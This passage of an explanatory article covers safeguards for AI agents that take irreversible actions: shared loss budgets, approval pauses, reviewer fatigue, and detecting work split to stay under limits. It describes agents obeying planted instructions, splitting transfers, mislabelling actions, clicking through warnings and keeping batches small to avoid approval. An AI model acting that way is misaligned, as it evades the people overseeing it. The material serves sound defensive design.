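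Sometimes nobody knows whether an action took place, for instance because the connection failed after the agent sent its request. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only if the action definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. For the account-closing agent, this would occasionally count a closure that never happened, but that error is minor, whereas omitting real closures would let the agents exceed the limit.

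### Charging for what cannot be recovered

The company can count closures because most are about equally hard to fix. Mohammadi and co-author Laurent Bindschaedler designed their irreversibility budget for actions that differ much more. A purchasing agent can cancel a draft order at no cost, but a completed order is harder to reverse and a signed long-term contract is harder still, and a count would give all three the same weight.

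The irreversibility budget charges each action for its residual loss. Nobody knows that loss in advance, so the charge is set at a level the loss will stay below with a chosen probability. The 52% charge in the simulation of purchasing agents corresponds to a probability of 95%. If an action can cause losses that have no common unit, such as money and leaked data, the charge can be a list with one amount for each type of loss.

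A service outside the agent's control sets how much each action adds to the running total, based on the action's type. A registry determines the type from the tool the agent calls and the form of its request. If no type matches exactly, the registry applies the possible type that adds the most. An agent that has obeyed a planted instruction therefore can't reduce the amount added for an irreversible transfer by describing it as refundable.

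Each agent has a ledger, which records what it has reserved and what it has spent. There is another ledger for each workflow, a group of agents working on one job, and another for the company. When an agent proposes an action, the software takes these steps:

1. It gets the charge, c, from the pricing service.
2. It opens the ledgers of the agent, the workflow and the company, and lets no other request change them until it has finished.
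3. In each ledger, it adds c to the amounts already reserved and spent. If any of the three sums exceeds that ledger's limit, it refuses the action and changes nothing.
4. If all three ledgers have room, it adds c to the reserved amount in each.
5. It gives the agent a reservation number, and the agent can act.

Afterwards, the software either confirms the reservation and counts the reserved amount as used, or cancels it if the agent did not act. A reservation confirmed twice must count only once, and the ledgers must survive a crash.

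Suppose an agent requests a $20,000 purchase, which has a charge of $10,400. The agent has $30,000 left in its ledger and the workflow has $50,000 left, but the company has already reserved or spent $245,000 of its $250,000. The purchase would bring the company's total to $255,400, so the software rejects it and leaves all three ledgers unchanged. A per-action check with a $50,000 ceiling would have allowed it.

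Reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second in Mohammadi's test, which is negligible compared with the time an agent needs to decide on a purchase. But the test used one computer and kept the ledgers in its memory. A company with agents on many computers would need permanent ledgers that all the agents could rely on, and Mohammadi did not measure how much time that would add.

### What the simulation found

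The simulated trading day has 1,000 steps. On an ordinary step, each of the 50 agents has a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase, typically for around $15,000. Together they would propose about 25 purchases in a day without a price alert. The alert raises the chance to 5% for 50 steps, which adds about 125 purchases. Mohammadi simulated the day 300 times with per-action checks on the size and frequency of purchases and another 300 times with the irreversibility budget added.

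The budget kept losses within the tolerance in every run, and they averaged 48% of it. That average follows from the charge of 52 cents per dollar of purchases. At that rate, a budget of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of purchases. The company recovers three-quarters of the purchases' value on average, so it loses about $120,000.

This calculation does not depend on the number of agents, and the budget kept losses at about 48% for every group size Mohammadi tried. With per-action checks, losses grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents, from 2.4 times the tolerance with 50 agents to 9.7 times with 200 and 48 times with 1,000.

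The budget made splitting a transfer much less useful to an attacker. In one test, agents working together for an attacker divided a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the per-action checks. With only those checks, the whole amount went through, and the company's losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. With the budget, only $459,000 went through, however small the orders were, because their charges add up to the charge for the whole transfer.

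A company could instead wait for losses to appear and then stop all its agents. Mohammadi tested such a circuit breaker, which halted the agents once observed losses reached the tolerance. When the breaker detected losses instantly, total losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When it detected them 50 steps late, after the burst had ended, total losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, nearly as much as with per-action checks alone.

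Mohammadi counts both results as failures, but the instant circuit breaker did rather well. It exceeded the tolerance by only 3% and let the agents buy roughly twice as much as the budget did. But companies seldom learn of a loss instantly. A company may need weeks to find out how much of a payment a supplier will return, and by then the agents have finished buying.

### When the charges are wrong

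The ledgers guarantee only that the charges stay within the limit. If the charges are too low, losses can exceed the tolerance while the ledger totals are still below the limit. This happened in 32% of runs when Mohammadi halved the charges, which has the same effect as doubling the limit. Charges that are too high cause a problem that is easier to notice, because they block purchases. At four times the correct charge, the agents could carry out only 5% of the purchases they proposed, by value. A designer who is unsure of a charge should therefore set it on the high side.

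A company could use the same charge for every type of action instead of setting one for each, but it would get less work done. On a mixture of refundable and final transactions, separate charges let through 1.8 times as much value as a limit on the transactions' face value, and 1.7 times as much as the best limit with a single charge. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

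Separate charges also give an attacker a reason to falsify an action's type. When agents working together passed off final transfers as refundable, about $1 million went through and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The registry is meant to prevent this, but the company then has to trust whoever maintains it. A mistake in the registry, such as still listing a supplier's orders as refundable after the supplier has changed its terms, would have the same effect as a lie by the agent.

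The hardest failure to prevent occurs when a shared trigger makes every charge too low at once. For example, 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance when the price alert also reduced recoveries. Mohammadi tried raising the charges once software detected the burst. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than no detection.

The burst fills the budget too quickly for a late correction to help. It brings 2.5 purchases a step, each charged at about $7,800, so it adds nearly $20,000 a step and would fill even an empty budget in 13 steps. Basing the charges on recoveries in bad conditions from the start is safer, although the agents will then get less done on ordinary days. Mohammadi regards setting charges that account for such shared causes as the main unsolved problem.

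### Evidence from recorded runs

The simulation assumes that a shared trigger makes many agents act alike. To test this, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench (which tests agents on customer-service tasks) and AgentDojo (which tests how they respond to planted instructions). Actions with an outside effect, such as payments and deletions, made up 22% of tool calls. A typical agent took few of them, mostly near the end of its run, so no agent produced a burst by itself.

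Mohammadi took 165 τ-bench tasks with at least three runs each and treated each task's runs as a group of agents in the same situation. The runs agreed on which outside effect to cause far more often than they would by chance, by up to 198 standard deviations. Some of this agreement is expected, because agents that receive the same refund request should do the same thing.

The AgentDojo runs are better evidence because the agents had different jobs and shared only the planted instruction. These runs produced the 84% average agreement used earlier to estimate how much of a batch an attack could spoil. Even the instruction with the least consistent results produced the same kind of effect in 48% of its runs.

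The recorded runs therefore support the assumption that agents act together, but they involve no real money, so they can't show how often a trigger also reduces recovery. The simulation can't show this either, because Mohammadi chose how much the company would recover and then set the charges to match. A real company would have to estimate its charges from past refunds and losses, and it may have few records from bad days.

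The simulation also leaves out refunds that would free part of the budget, so it probably overestimates how much useful work a budget stops. It does not test whether ledgers on several computers would stay correct if the computers lost contact. If two computers can each spend the last $10,000 of the same budget, the ledger reports the overspending without preventing it.

### Ordinary work after a burst

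Even with correct charges, a shared budget can stop work that nobody wanted to stop. In the simulation, it let through all the ordinary purchases before the price alert and 14% of those in the burst. That used up the budget, so routine purchases had to wait until the next window. An attacker could cause the same stoppage by using up the budget or making reservations and never acting on them.

Smaller limits inside the shared one can reduce the damage. In one test, a workflow that bought far too much left another with 48% of its normal output. When Mohammadi limited each workflow to 60% of the company's budget, the other's output rose to 89%. With a limit of 5% for each spender, the amount an attacker could move by splitting fell from $459,000 to $200,000. Letting people approve up to 50 further actions per window restored 93% of the ordinary work after the burst, and added $75,000 of exposure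 that the company had knowingly accepted.

The account-closing agents have a milder version of this problem. The clean-up would use up the limit of 200 closures in 72 seconds, and everyday closures might then wait until the next day. Since nobody is waiting for a dormant account to close, the company can accept the delay and keep a single limit. If the same agents also closed accounts at their owners' request, the company should reserve part of the limit for those closures, because the owners may have a legal right to prompt deletion of their data.

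## What happens when the threshold is reached

The designer has to decide beforehand what the software will do when the account-closing agents reach their limit of 200 closures. The usual responses are:

| Response | What the agents do after 200 closures | Who can let them continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Stop | Nobody at the screen | It holds up intended work too |
| Soft block | Stop until someone dismisses a warning | The person at the screen | People dismiss warnings easily |
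| Pause for approval | Stop and send a request | A designated approver | The approver needs time and information |
| Slower rate | Continue, for example at 100 closures an hour | Nobody has to | Damage continues until someone notices |
| Staged release | Close another batch after each successful check | Whoever checks the batches | A new fault can appear in a later batch |

A pause for approval is a hard block that someone other than the agent can lift. A soft block gives little protection if the agent can dismiss the warning. An agent that operates a whole computer can click "Continue" as easily as a person can, so the warning has to appear on a screen the agent cannot control.

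A slower rate seems like a mild compromise, but it helps only if somebody finds the fault in the extra time. Take the missing app sign-ins again, with a tenth of the closures wrong and a 1 in 720 chance per hour that a locked-out customer tries to sign in. If the agents close r accounts an hour, the expected number of attempts after t hours is

0.1 × r × t² / (2 × 720)

At 10,000 closures an hour, the expected number of complaints reaches one after 1.2 hours, when the agents have closed 12,000 accounts. At 100 an hour, it reaches one after 12 hours and 1,200 closures. Working a hundred times more slowly therefore reduces the damage before the first expected complaint only tenfold. Even at the slower rate, the agents will have wrongly locked out 120 customers by then, six times what the company can accept, and the whole clean-up would take 400 hours.

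### What European trading rules require

European law requires securities firms to combine several of these responses. Article 15 of the EU rules on algorithmic trading, headed *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires firms to set a maximum value and volume for orders and a maximum number of messages to the market. Firms must also count how many times an algorithm has applied its trading strategy. At a preset number, the trading system switches off automatically, even if there is no sign of a fault, and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

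Article 15 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, on a temporary basis and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. This is much narrower than the approval in Microsoft's directory program, where an administrator turns the whole protection off.

After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, reviewed how firms apply these controls. The review led to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding but explains what ESMA expects supervisors to look for.

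According to the briefing, firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks. Traders and trading desks must not be able to override a hard block, and traders must not be able to get past it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Soft blocks should have lower limits, so that they warn the trader before the hard block is reached, and repeated warnings should alert the staff who monitor trading. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details.

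Trading algorithms often divide a large "parent" order into many "child" orders. In the same briefing, ESMA considers limits on child orders alone insufficient, because each can be small while the parent is far too large. It expects firms to limit both, and to compare the running total of the child orders with the size of the parent in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. The same check would suit an agent with 40 refunds to issue. If the agent loops and keeps paying the same customers, each refund may pass its own check, but the total will soon exceed the value of the 40 refunds.

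### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

A mistake at Citigroup's London trading company tested most of these responses within 15 minutes. Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the company, and each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes which controls worked.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth USD 58 million. The order form accepted either an amount of money or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed the dollar amount into the units field. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth USD 444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended value.

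At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings (65 hard blocks and 646 soft ones). Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without noticing the mistake. The hard blocks stopped USD 248 billion of the basket. Another pop-up then showed the total value of the rest, about USD 196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The desk had a hard block of USD 2 billion on each stock, but the average stock in the basket was worth only about USD 1.3 billion. It had no hard block on the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Even a total limit of USD 58 billion, a thousand times the intended order, would have stopped the entire basket.

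The remaining orders went to the bank's electronic trading system, which blocked seven of them at once. An algorithm then began to sell the other USD 189 billion in small portions spread over the day. When the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders at 09:10, the algorithm had sold USD 1.4 billion, less than 1% of its total. The slow schedule gave the trader time to react, and automatic controls also limited the sales by suspending 242 orders worth USD 163 billion. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% in the first five minutes. Citigroup lost USD 48 million on the trades, and the two fines came to about £62 million.

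The staff who should have raised the alarm did not help. The team that monitored the bank's own orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake because of planned leave. That desk did not act on 284 alerts. A third team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

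The FCA criticised the bank for letting traders dismiss the warnings without scrolling through them, but forced scrolling would have helped little, since few people would read 711 lines carefully. A trader who had to retype the intended value, as ESMA now recommends, would probably have typed 58 million, and the software could have rejected the mismatch. The second pop-up showed the correct total, but the trader had just dismissed hundreds of warnings and had nothing on the screen to compare it with.

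### How much a reviewer can check

A pause for approval gives the decision to someone who, unlike the trader, is not in the middle of the job, but that person needs enough time to decide. The estimate of 333 hours to check all 40,000 closures is based on 30 seconds each, which may be optimistic. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they approved or rejected an agent's proposed actions. When people had a full log of the agent's work, the median decision took 39 seconds. At that pace, checking the clean-up would take 429 hours. When they had only a short description, the median fell to 16 seconds, but they approved more than half of the unsafe actions.

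A clerk who spends an hour a day on reviews can check 120 accounts at 30 seconds each. The designer should work out this capacity before choosing a limit. If more accounts need checking than the clerk has time for, the queue will grow or the checks will become superficial.

Random sampling makes the work manageable. If a share f of the closures is wrong and the reviewer checks m of them at random, the probability that the sample contains at least one mistake is

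1 − (1 − f)^m

This gives:

| Accounts checked | Time | 10% wrong | 5% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 15 minutes | 95% | 77% | 25% | 3% |
| 59 | 30 minutes | 99.8% | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 300 | 2.5 hours | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 25 hours | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

The size of the batch hardly affects the chance of finding an error, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample. Checking 29 accounts is enough to reveal the missing app sign-ins with 95% probability, whether the batch contains 2,000 closures or 40,000. But checking even 300 accounts would reveal scattered errors that affect 0.1% of the batch only about a quarter of the time.

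The company can accept that weakness because scattered mistakes cost it little, and a small sample easily finds the fault that would cost $324,000. If the company couldn't tolerate even one wrong closure, someone would have to check every account instead of a sample.

The software has to choose the sample, because an agent that picks its own examples may pick the ones it is surest of. The sample also shouldn't be the first 29 accounts on the list, because if the agent stops applying a rule after 400 accounts, those 29 won't show the error.

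A single mistake in the sample does not prove a shared fault. Suppose scattered mistakes occur at a rate of 0.1% and the app's sign-ins go missing on one afternoon in a hundred. A sample of 29 will contain a mistake on 95% of the faulty afternoons and on 3% of the others. Since faulty afternoons are rare, only about one in four samples with a mistake will come from a faulty afternoon. If another 29 accounts also contain a mistake, the probability of a fault rises to 92%, and if they contain none, it falls below 2%. Often the reviewer can avoid checking a second sample by looking at the account with the mistake, which may show that the customer uses only the app.

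### How carefully people approve

The figures in the table assume that the reviewer recognises every mistake in the sample, but people who approve agents' actions often miss mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous ones get through. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

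The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic uses these results to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline within sessions is a warning against asking too often. Claude Code also has a volume threshold, based on the number of blocked actions. It goes back to asking the user after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

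Survey results are similar. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent.

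Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

Inattentive reviewers make samples much less useful. If the reviewer recognises a share c of the wrong closures, f in the formula becomes c × f. A reviewer who did as well as Anthropic's testers (c = 0.136) would discover the missing app sign-ins from a sample of 29 accounts only 33% of the time, and would need to check 219 accounts to reach 95%. Comparing an account with payment records is a different task from reading a command, so c could be much higher here. It could also be lower, because a reviewer who approves without looking misses every mistake in the sample.

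With a volume threshold, people get fewer approval requests, each covering more actions, and there is some evidence that this helps. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those plan rejections are surely disagreements about method, but they still show that people read the plans.

Reducing the number of requests may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They received about 11 prompts instead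 of 18 but let through about 60%. Most of their rules were "ask", so they still had to make decisions during the day, and they then approved most of the actions they should have stopped. Yan compared whole designs, so the study cannot show why the second group did worse, but fewer prompts clearly did not make its members more careful.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Reviewers who start out careful can still fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

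The company kept up by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote about as many comments as before but approved twice as many changes without comment. The share of pull requests that got an automatic review rose from 19% to 84%.

It is not clear that this did any harm. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed low, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, though their measures would miss many kinds of defect. The worry for a volume threshold is that the approval step remained while much of the checking behind it disappeared. A company that only counts approvals would not notice this, so it should also record how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they reject one.

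A company can also assign approvals to its most experienced people. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon would require a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, after a series of outages on its shopping site. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper cited internal documents that described incidents with a "high blast radius" and linked some of them to changes made with AI.

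Amazon disputes both the rule and the reason for it. The company told Fortune that it does not require such a sign-off, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that AI-written code caused none of them. It said that in that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an early version of a document for the company's meeting about the outages named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting.

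The reported rule would use senior engineers' time badly, whatever Amazon decided. It applies to every AI-assisted change by a junior engineer, so correcting a spelling mistake would need the same approval as rewriting the checkout. Roytburg also mentions a plan for "controlled friction" when engineers change the most critical parts of the site, which would direct attention to the changes that can do the most damage. Amazon's own explanation supports this approach. The company blamed systems that allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have, and a limit on impact works whether a person or an AI makes the error.

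### What the approver must see

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has authorized both the recipient and the tool, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

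Eighty volunteers each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
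| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a good screen cannot replace a hard block.

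Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original words, the exact action as recorded by trusted software, its combined effect, and links to the evidence, with any gaps marked as gaps. For a batch of closures, the approver should therefore see:

- the instruction that started the job, word for word
- the number of closures so far and the number proposed, next to the 50 of a normal day
- the effect, which is that customers lose access at once and their documents after 30 days
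- signs of a fault from a source other than the sign-in record, such as the number of these customers who paid for something in the past month
- a random sample of the accounts, with the evidence for each
- anything the software could not check

The comparison with payments is probably the most useful item. An approver might quickly agree to "Close 2,000 dormant accounts?" but will hesitate if the next line shows that 190 of the customers bought something last month.

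The approval should cover only the accounts on the list. If the agent adds or replaces any, the software has to ask for approval again. The limit of 200 should still apply to all other closures, so that the approval works like the extra allowance in Mohammadi's simulation.

The approver must also be free to refuse. ESMA expects traders' activity to be monitored by people outside their chain of command, and does not consider even the head of a trading desk independent of its traders. Similarly, a manager who wants a backlog cleared by Friday should not be the person who approves closing it.

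### If nobody answers

An approver who is ill, asleep or on leave may not answer a request. For account closures, the software should treat silence as a refusal and keep the agents stopped, because leaving a dormant account open for another week does almost no harm. If the software approved requests automatically after an hour, a fault that began on a Friday evening could continue all weekend.

The software should not depend on one recipient, who may not answer, as happened with the e-mail at Citigroup. If nobody responds, the software can send the request to a deputy after an hour, for example, and to a manager after three. The alerts that nobody acted on at Citigroup stopped no orders, but the automatic suspensions held back USD 163 billion.

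An approval request should also expire. If the approver returns after a week, some customers on the list may have started using their accounts again, so the agent has to prepare a new list.

Stopping is harmful for some work, such as restarting failed servers or paying wages. The designer of an agent that does this work has to decide in advance what it may keep doing while it waits for approval. A payroll agent might pay the same wages to the same people as last month, but hold new recipients and larger amounts until someone approves them. Any stop also needs to fall between payments, because stopping halfway through one could leave nobody sure whether the money was sent.

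### Releasing the clean-up in stages

The company can reduce the 50 hours of sampling for the clean-up by separating the agents' decisions from their actions. The agents first list every account in the backlog that they would close. As with Microsoft's directory program, a reviewer can then inspect the entire job before the agents close any accounts.

The reviewer then checks 300 accounts drawn at random from the whole list, which takes two and a half hours. If all 300 are truly dormant, the share of mistakes in the list is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Because the sample covers both early and late parts of the list, it also accounts for an agent that lost a rule partway through. At 1%, a batch of 2,000 closures contains at most about 20 mistakes, the number the company can accept. If the reviewer finds one mistake and it proves to be isolated, the upper limit rises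 to about 1.6% and the batch size falls to 1,250.

Checking the list cannot reveal a fault in the closing process itself, such as a tool that also closes linked accounts. The agents therefore begin with 200 closures, and the reviewer checks 29 of them and their linked accounts before releasing the first batch of 2,000. If the company then releases one batch each working day, and the reviewer checks another 29 after each, the clean-up takes about a month and less than eight hours of the reviewer's time. If customers get an automatic e-mail when their accounts close, most complaints about one batch should arrive before the next begins, and the clerks can reopen 20 accounts in half a day.

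The clean-up now takes a month instead of an afternoon, but the delay matters little when the accounts have been dormant for a year. A fault that starts in a later batch could still close many wrong accounts before the next check. The software should therefore compare every closure with the approved list and stop the agents at the first account that is not on it.

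## Activity that stays under the threshold

None of these responses happens if the running total never exceeds the limit. Suppose the company's limit of 200 closures applied to each run of the agent, and the total reset to zero between runs. The agent could clear the backlog of 40,000 accounts in 200 runs of 200 closures. If the mobile app's sign-ins were missing, it would wrongly close 4,000 accounts without asking for approval.

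A shared total that carries over from one run to the next closes this gap, and it blocked most of the split transfer in Mohammadi's simulation. Splitting is still worth looking for, because it can reveal actions that nobody thought to count. Harm can also build up too slowly to reach the limit within the time window, or build up across several kinds of action with separate limits.

### Why an agent divides its work

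An agent can split a job without trying to avoid approval. If the tool for closing accounts accepts at most 100 per call, closing 400 takes four calls. If the software refuses a request to close 300 accounts, the agent may treat the refusal as an ordinary error and send two requests of 150. An agent that scores better in training when it finishes without interruption may also learn to work in small batches, because those finish without being interrupted.

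People can also deliberately get an agent to split its work. An attacker may do this to stay unnoticed, and an employee tired of waiting for approvals may tell the agent to keep its batches small.

| Cause | Sign | Repair | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool limits batch size | Most calls are exactly the tool's maximum size | Add up all the calls that belong to one job | Separate jobs may look like one if the same clerk starts them |
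| The agent retries after a refusal | Smaller requests for the same accounts follow a refused one | Hold the refused accounts until a person decides | A properly corrected list is held too |
| The agent is rewarded for avoiding interruptions | Runs end just below the limit with accounts still waiting | Stop scoring approval requests as failures | The agent may ask when it doesn't need to |
| Someone wants to avoid review | Related requests come through several users or agents | Keep one total for all of them and investigate the pattern | Ordinary teamwork can look the same |

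The software can add up the parts of a job regardless of why the agent divided it. The motive matters only afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to fix a tool, retrain an agent or investigate a person. American law on cash deposits separates the total from the motive in the same way.

### Cash deposits and structuring

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. The federal regulation in the eCFR, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count together, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible for these reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000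 in a personal account and later that day $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows about both deposits, it must report $11,000, whatever the customer's reasons for making them separately.

Structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid such a report, is a separate crime under the U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, says that structuring can involve any amount, on one or more days, at one or more institutions. A series of smaller deposits over a week can therefore be a crime even if no single day's total requires a report.

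The crime depends on purpose, which is hard to prove from a list of deposits. The government must show that the person arranged the transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones, and intended to avoid the report. In 1994 the Supreme Court also required proof that the person knew structuring was illegal, but Congress then removed that requirement.

Investigators who rely mainly on a pattern of transactions below the threshold can seize money that has no known criminal source. For a 2017 audit called *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, staff of the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined a random sample of investigations in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money or property, mostly from businesses that handle cash. Auditors could determine the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of them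 (91%), they found no evidence that it came from crime or was used for another crime. Investigators established tax violations in only 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

Most interviews with the owners took place after the seizure. In 54 investigations the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered them. The reports exist to help find crimes such as money laundering, and by that standard most of the alarms were false. The owners may still have been structuring, which is illegal even with honestly earned money.

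The tax service stopped most such seizures in October 2014. Under FinCEN's 2025 guidance, transactions close to $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the rules. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury is considering raising the reporting thresholds and taking into account how long a bank has known the customer.

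The designer of the account-closing agent can adopt the duty to add up transactions without adopting the seizures. The software should stop any job whose parts add up to more than 200 closures. If it finds only a suspicious pattern, it should send the job to a clerk for review, since an unnecessary review takes a few minutes and a mistaken shutdown may waste a day's work.

### How to measure bunching

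If people or agents keep their work below a limit, unusually many cases should fall just under it and unusually few just above. Economists call this bunching. They measure it by estimating how many cases would fall in each size range without the limit, and subtracting that number from the actual count:

Excess = observed cases just below the limit − expected cases there

The expected number is hard to estimate. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, could estimate it from earlier contracts because the Czech Republic introduced new thresholds for public contracts in July 2006. Below a threshold, officials no longer had to open the competition to every company and could choose whom to invite, as long as they invited at least five. The officials also estimated each contract's value themselves, so they had both a reason and an opportunity to keep it low.

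The data covered more than 45,000 contracts, worth over $52 billion, from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, more clearly in construction and services than in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was a company with hidden owners tripled. Palguta and Pertold cannot prove corruption in any one contract, but saving paperwork would not explain why these companies won more often.

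They also found less bunching when they used the pre-reform distribution than when they looked only at the later contracts. Some of the apparent bunching was evidently unrelated to the thresholds. For instance, people would often set budgets at or just below a round number even without a threshold.

A comparison over time can still mislead if something else changed at the same moment. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing similar public bodies in Colombia that faced different thresholds at the same time. Colombian law sorts these bodies by annual budget. In 2019, the first threshold was about $7,100 for a body in the lowest category and about $11,000 for one in the next category, whose budget might be only slightly larger. Contracts from 2018 to March 2024 bunched below each group's own thresholds, whereas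 if round numbers had caused the bunching, both groups should have bunched at the same values.

The study also distinguished two ways an official can keep a contract below a threshold, which are shifting it by lowering its estimated value and splitting it into several contracts. Shifting leaves the number of contracts unchanged and mostly affects those slightly above the threshold. Splitting adds contracts and can reduce the number far above the threshold. Shifting was the main method at the lower threshold, and splitting seemed to be at the higher one.

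The same reasoning works for agents. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 runs from before it introduced a limit of 200 per run. Afterwards, 35 jobs of 400 accounts no longer appear as single runs. The records would look different depending on what the agents did with them:

| Closures proposed in one run | Before the limit | If agents shrink the 35 jobs | If agents split each into two |
|---|---|---|---|
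| 180 or fewer | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 181 to 200 | 20 | 55 | 90 |
| More than 200 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,035 |

The excess is 35 runs if the agents shrink the jobs and 70 if they split them. Either excess is far too large to be chance when the expected count is 20. Shrinking the jobs would leave half the accounts open, while splitting them would close all the accounts without approval.

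The limit stops runs at 200, so the records have to show how many closures the agent proposed. An agent that stops there and asks for approval is working as the designer intended. To rule out other causes, such as a new tool with a maximum batch of 200, the company could give some agents a limit of 150 for a month. If their runs then bunch below 150, the agents are responding to the limit.

Bunching does not by itself show harm. In Colombia, Ivars and Olave Cruz found that manipulation around the lower threshold reduced the final price and did not affect the number of bids or how often the same companies won. One likely reason these results differ from the Czech ones is that Colombian officials still had to hold an auction below the threshold, while Czech officials could choose the bidders. An agent that stays under a volume threshold avoids human approval, so the Czech case is the closer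 comparison.

Ivars and Olave Cruz's model also suggests that officials split contracts less when each part involves a lot of work. An extra run takes an agent almost no work, so splitting will probably be attractive even when the limit is low.

### Harm that is too slow for the window

A fault in the agent's everyday work may never cause it to reach a limit, even if the company allows only 200 closures in any 24 hours and 2,000 in any 30 days. The agent makes 50 closures a day, which is a quarter of the first limit and three-quarters of the second. If the mobile app's sign-ins go missing and stay missing, five of those 50 are wrong each day, adding up to 150 mistakes in a month and 1,825 in a year.

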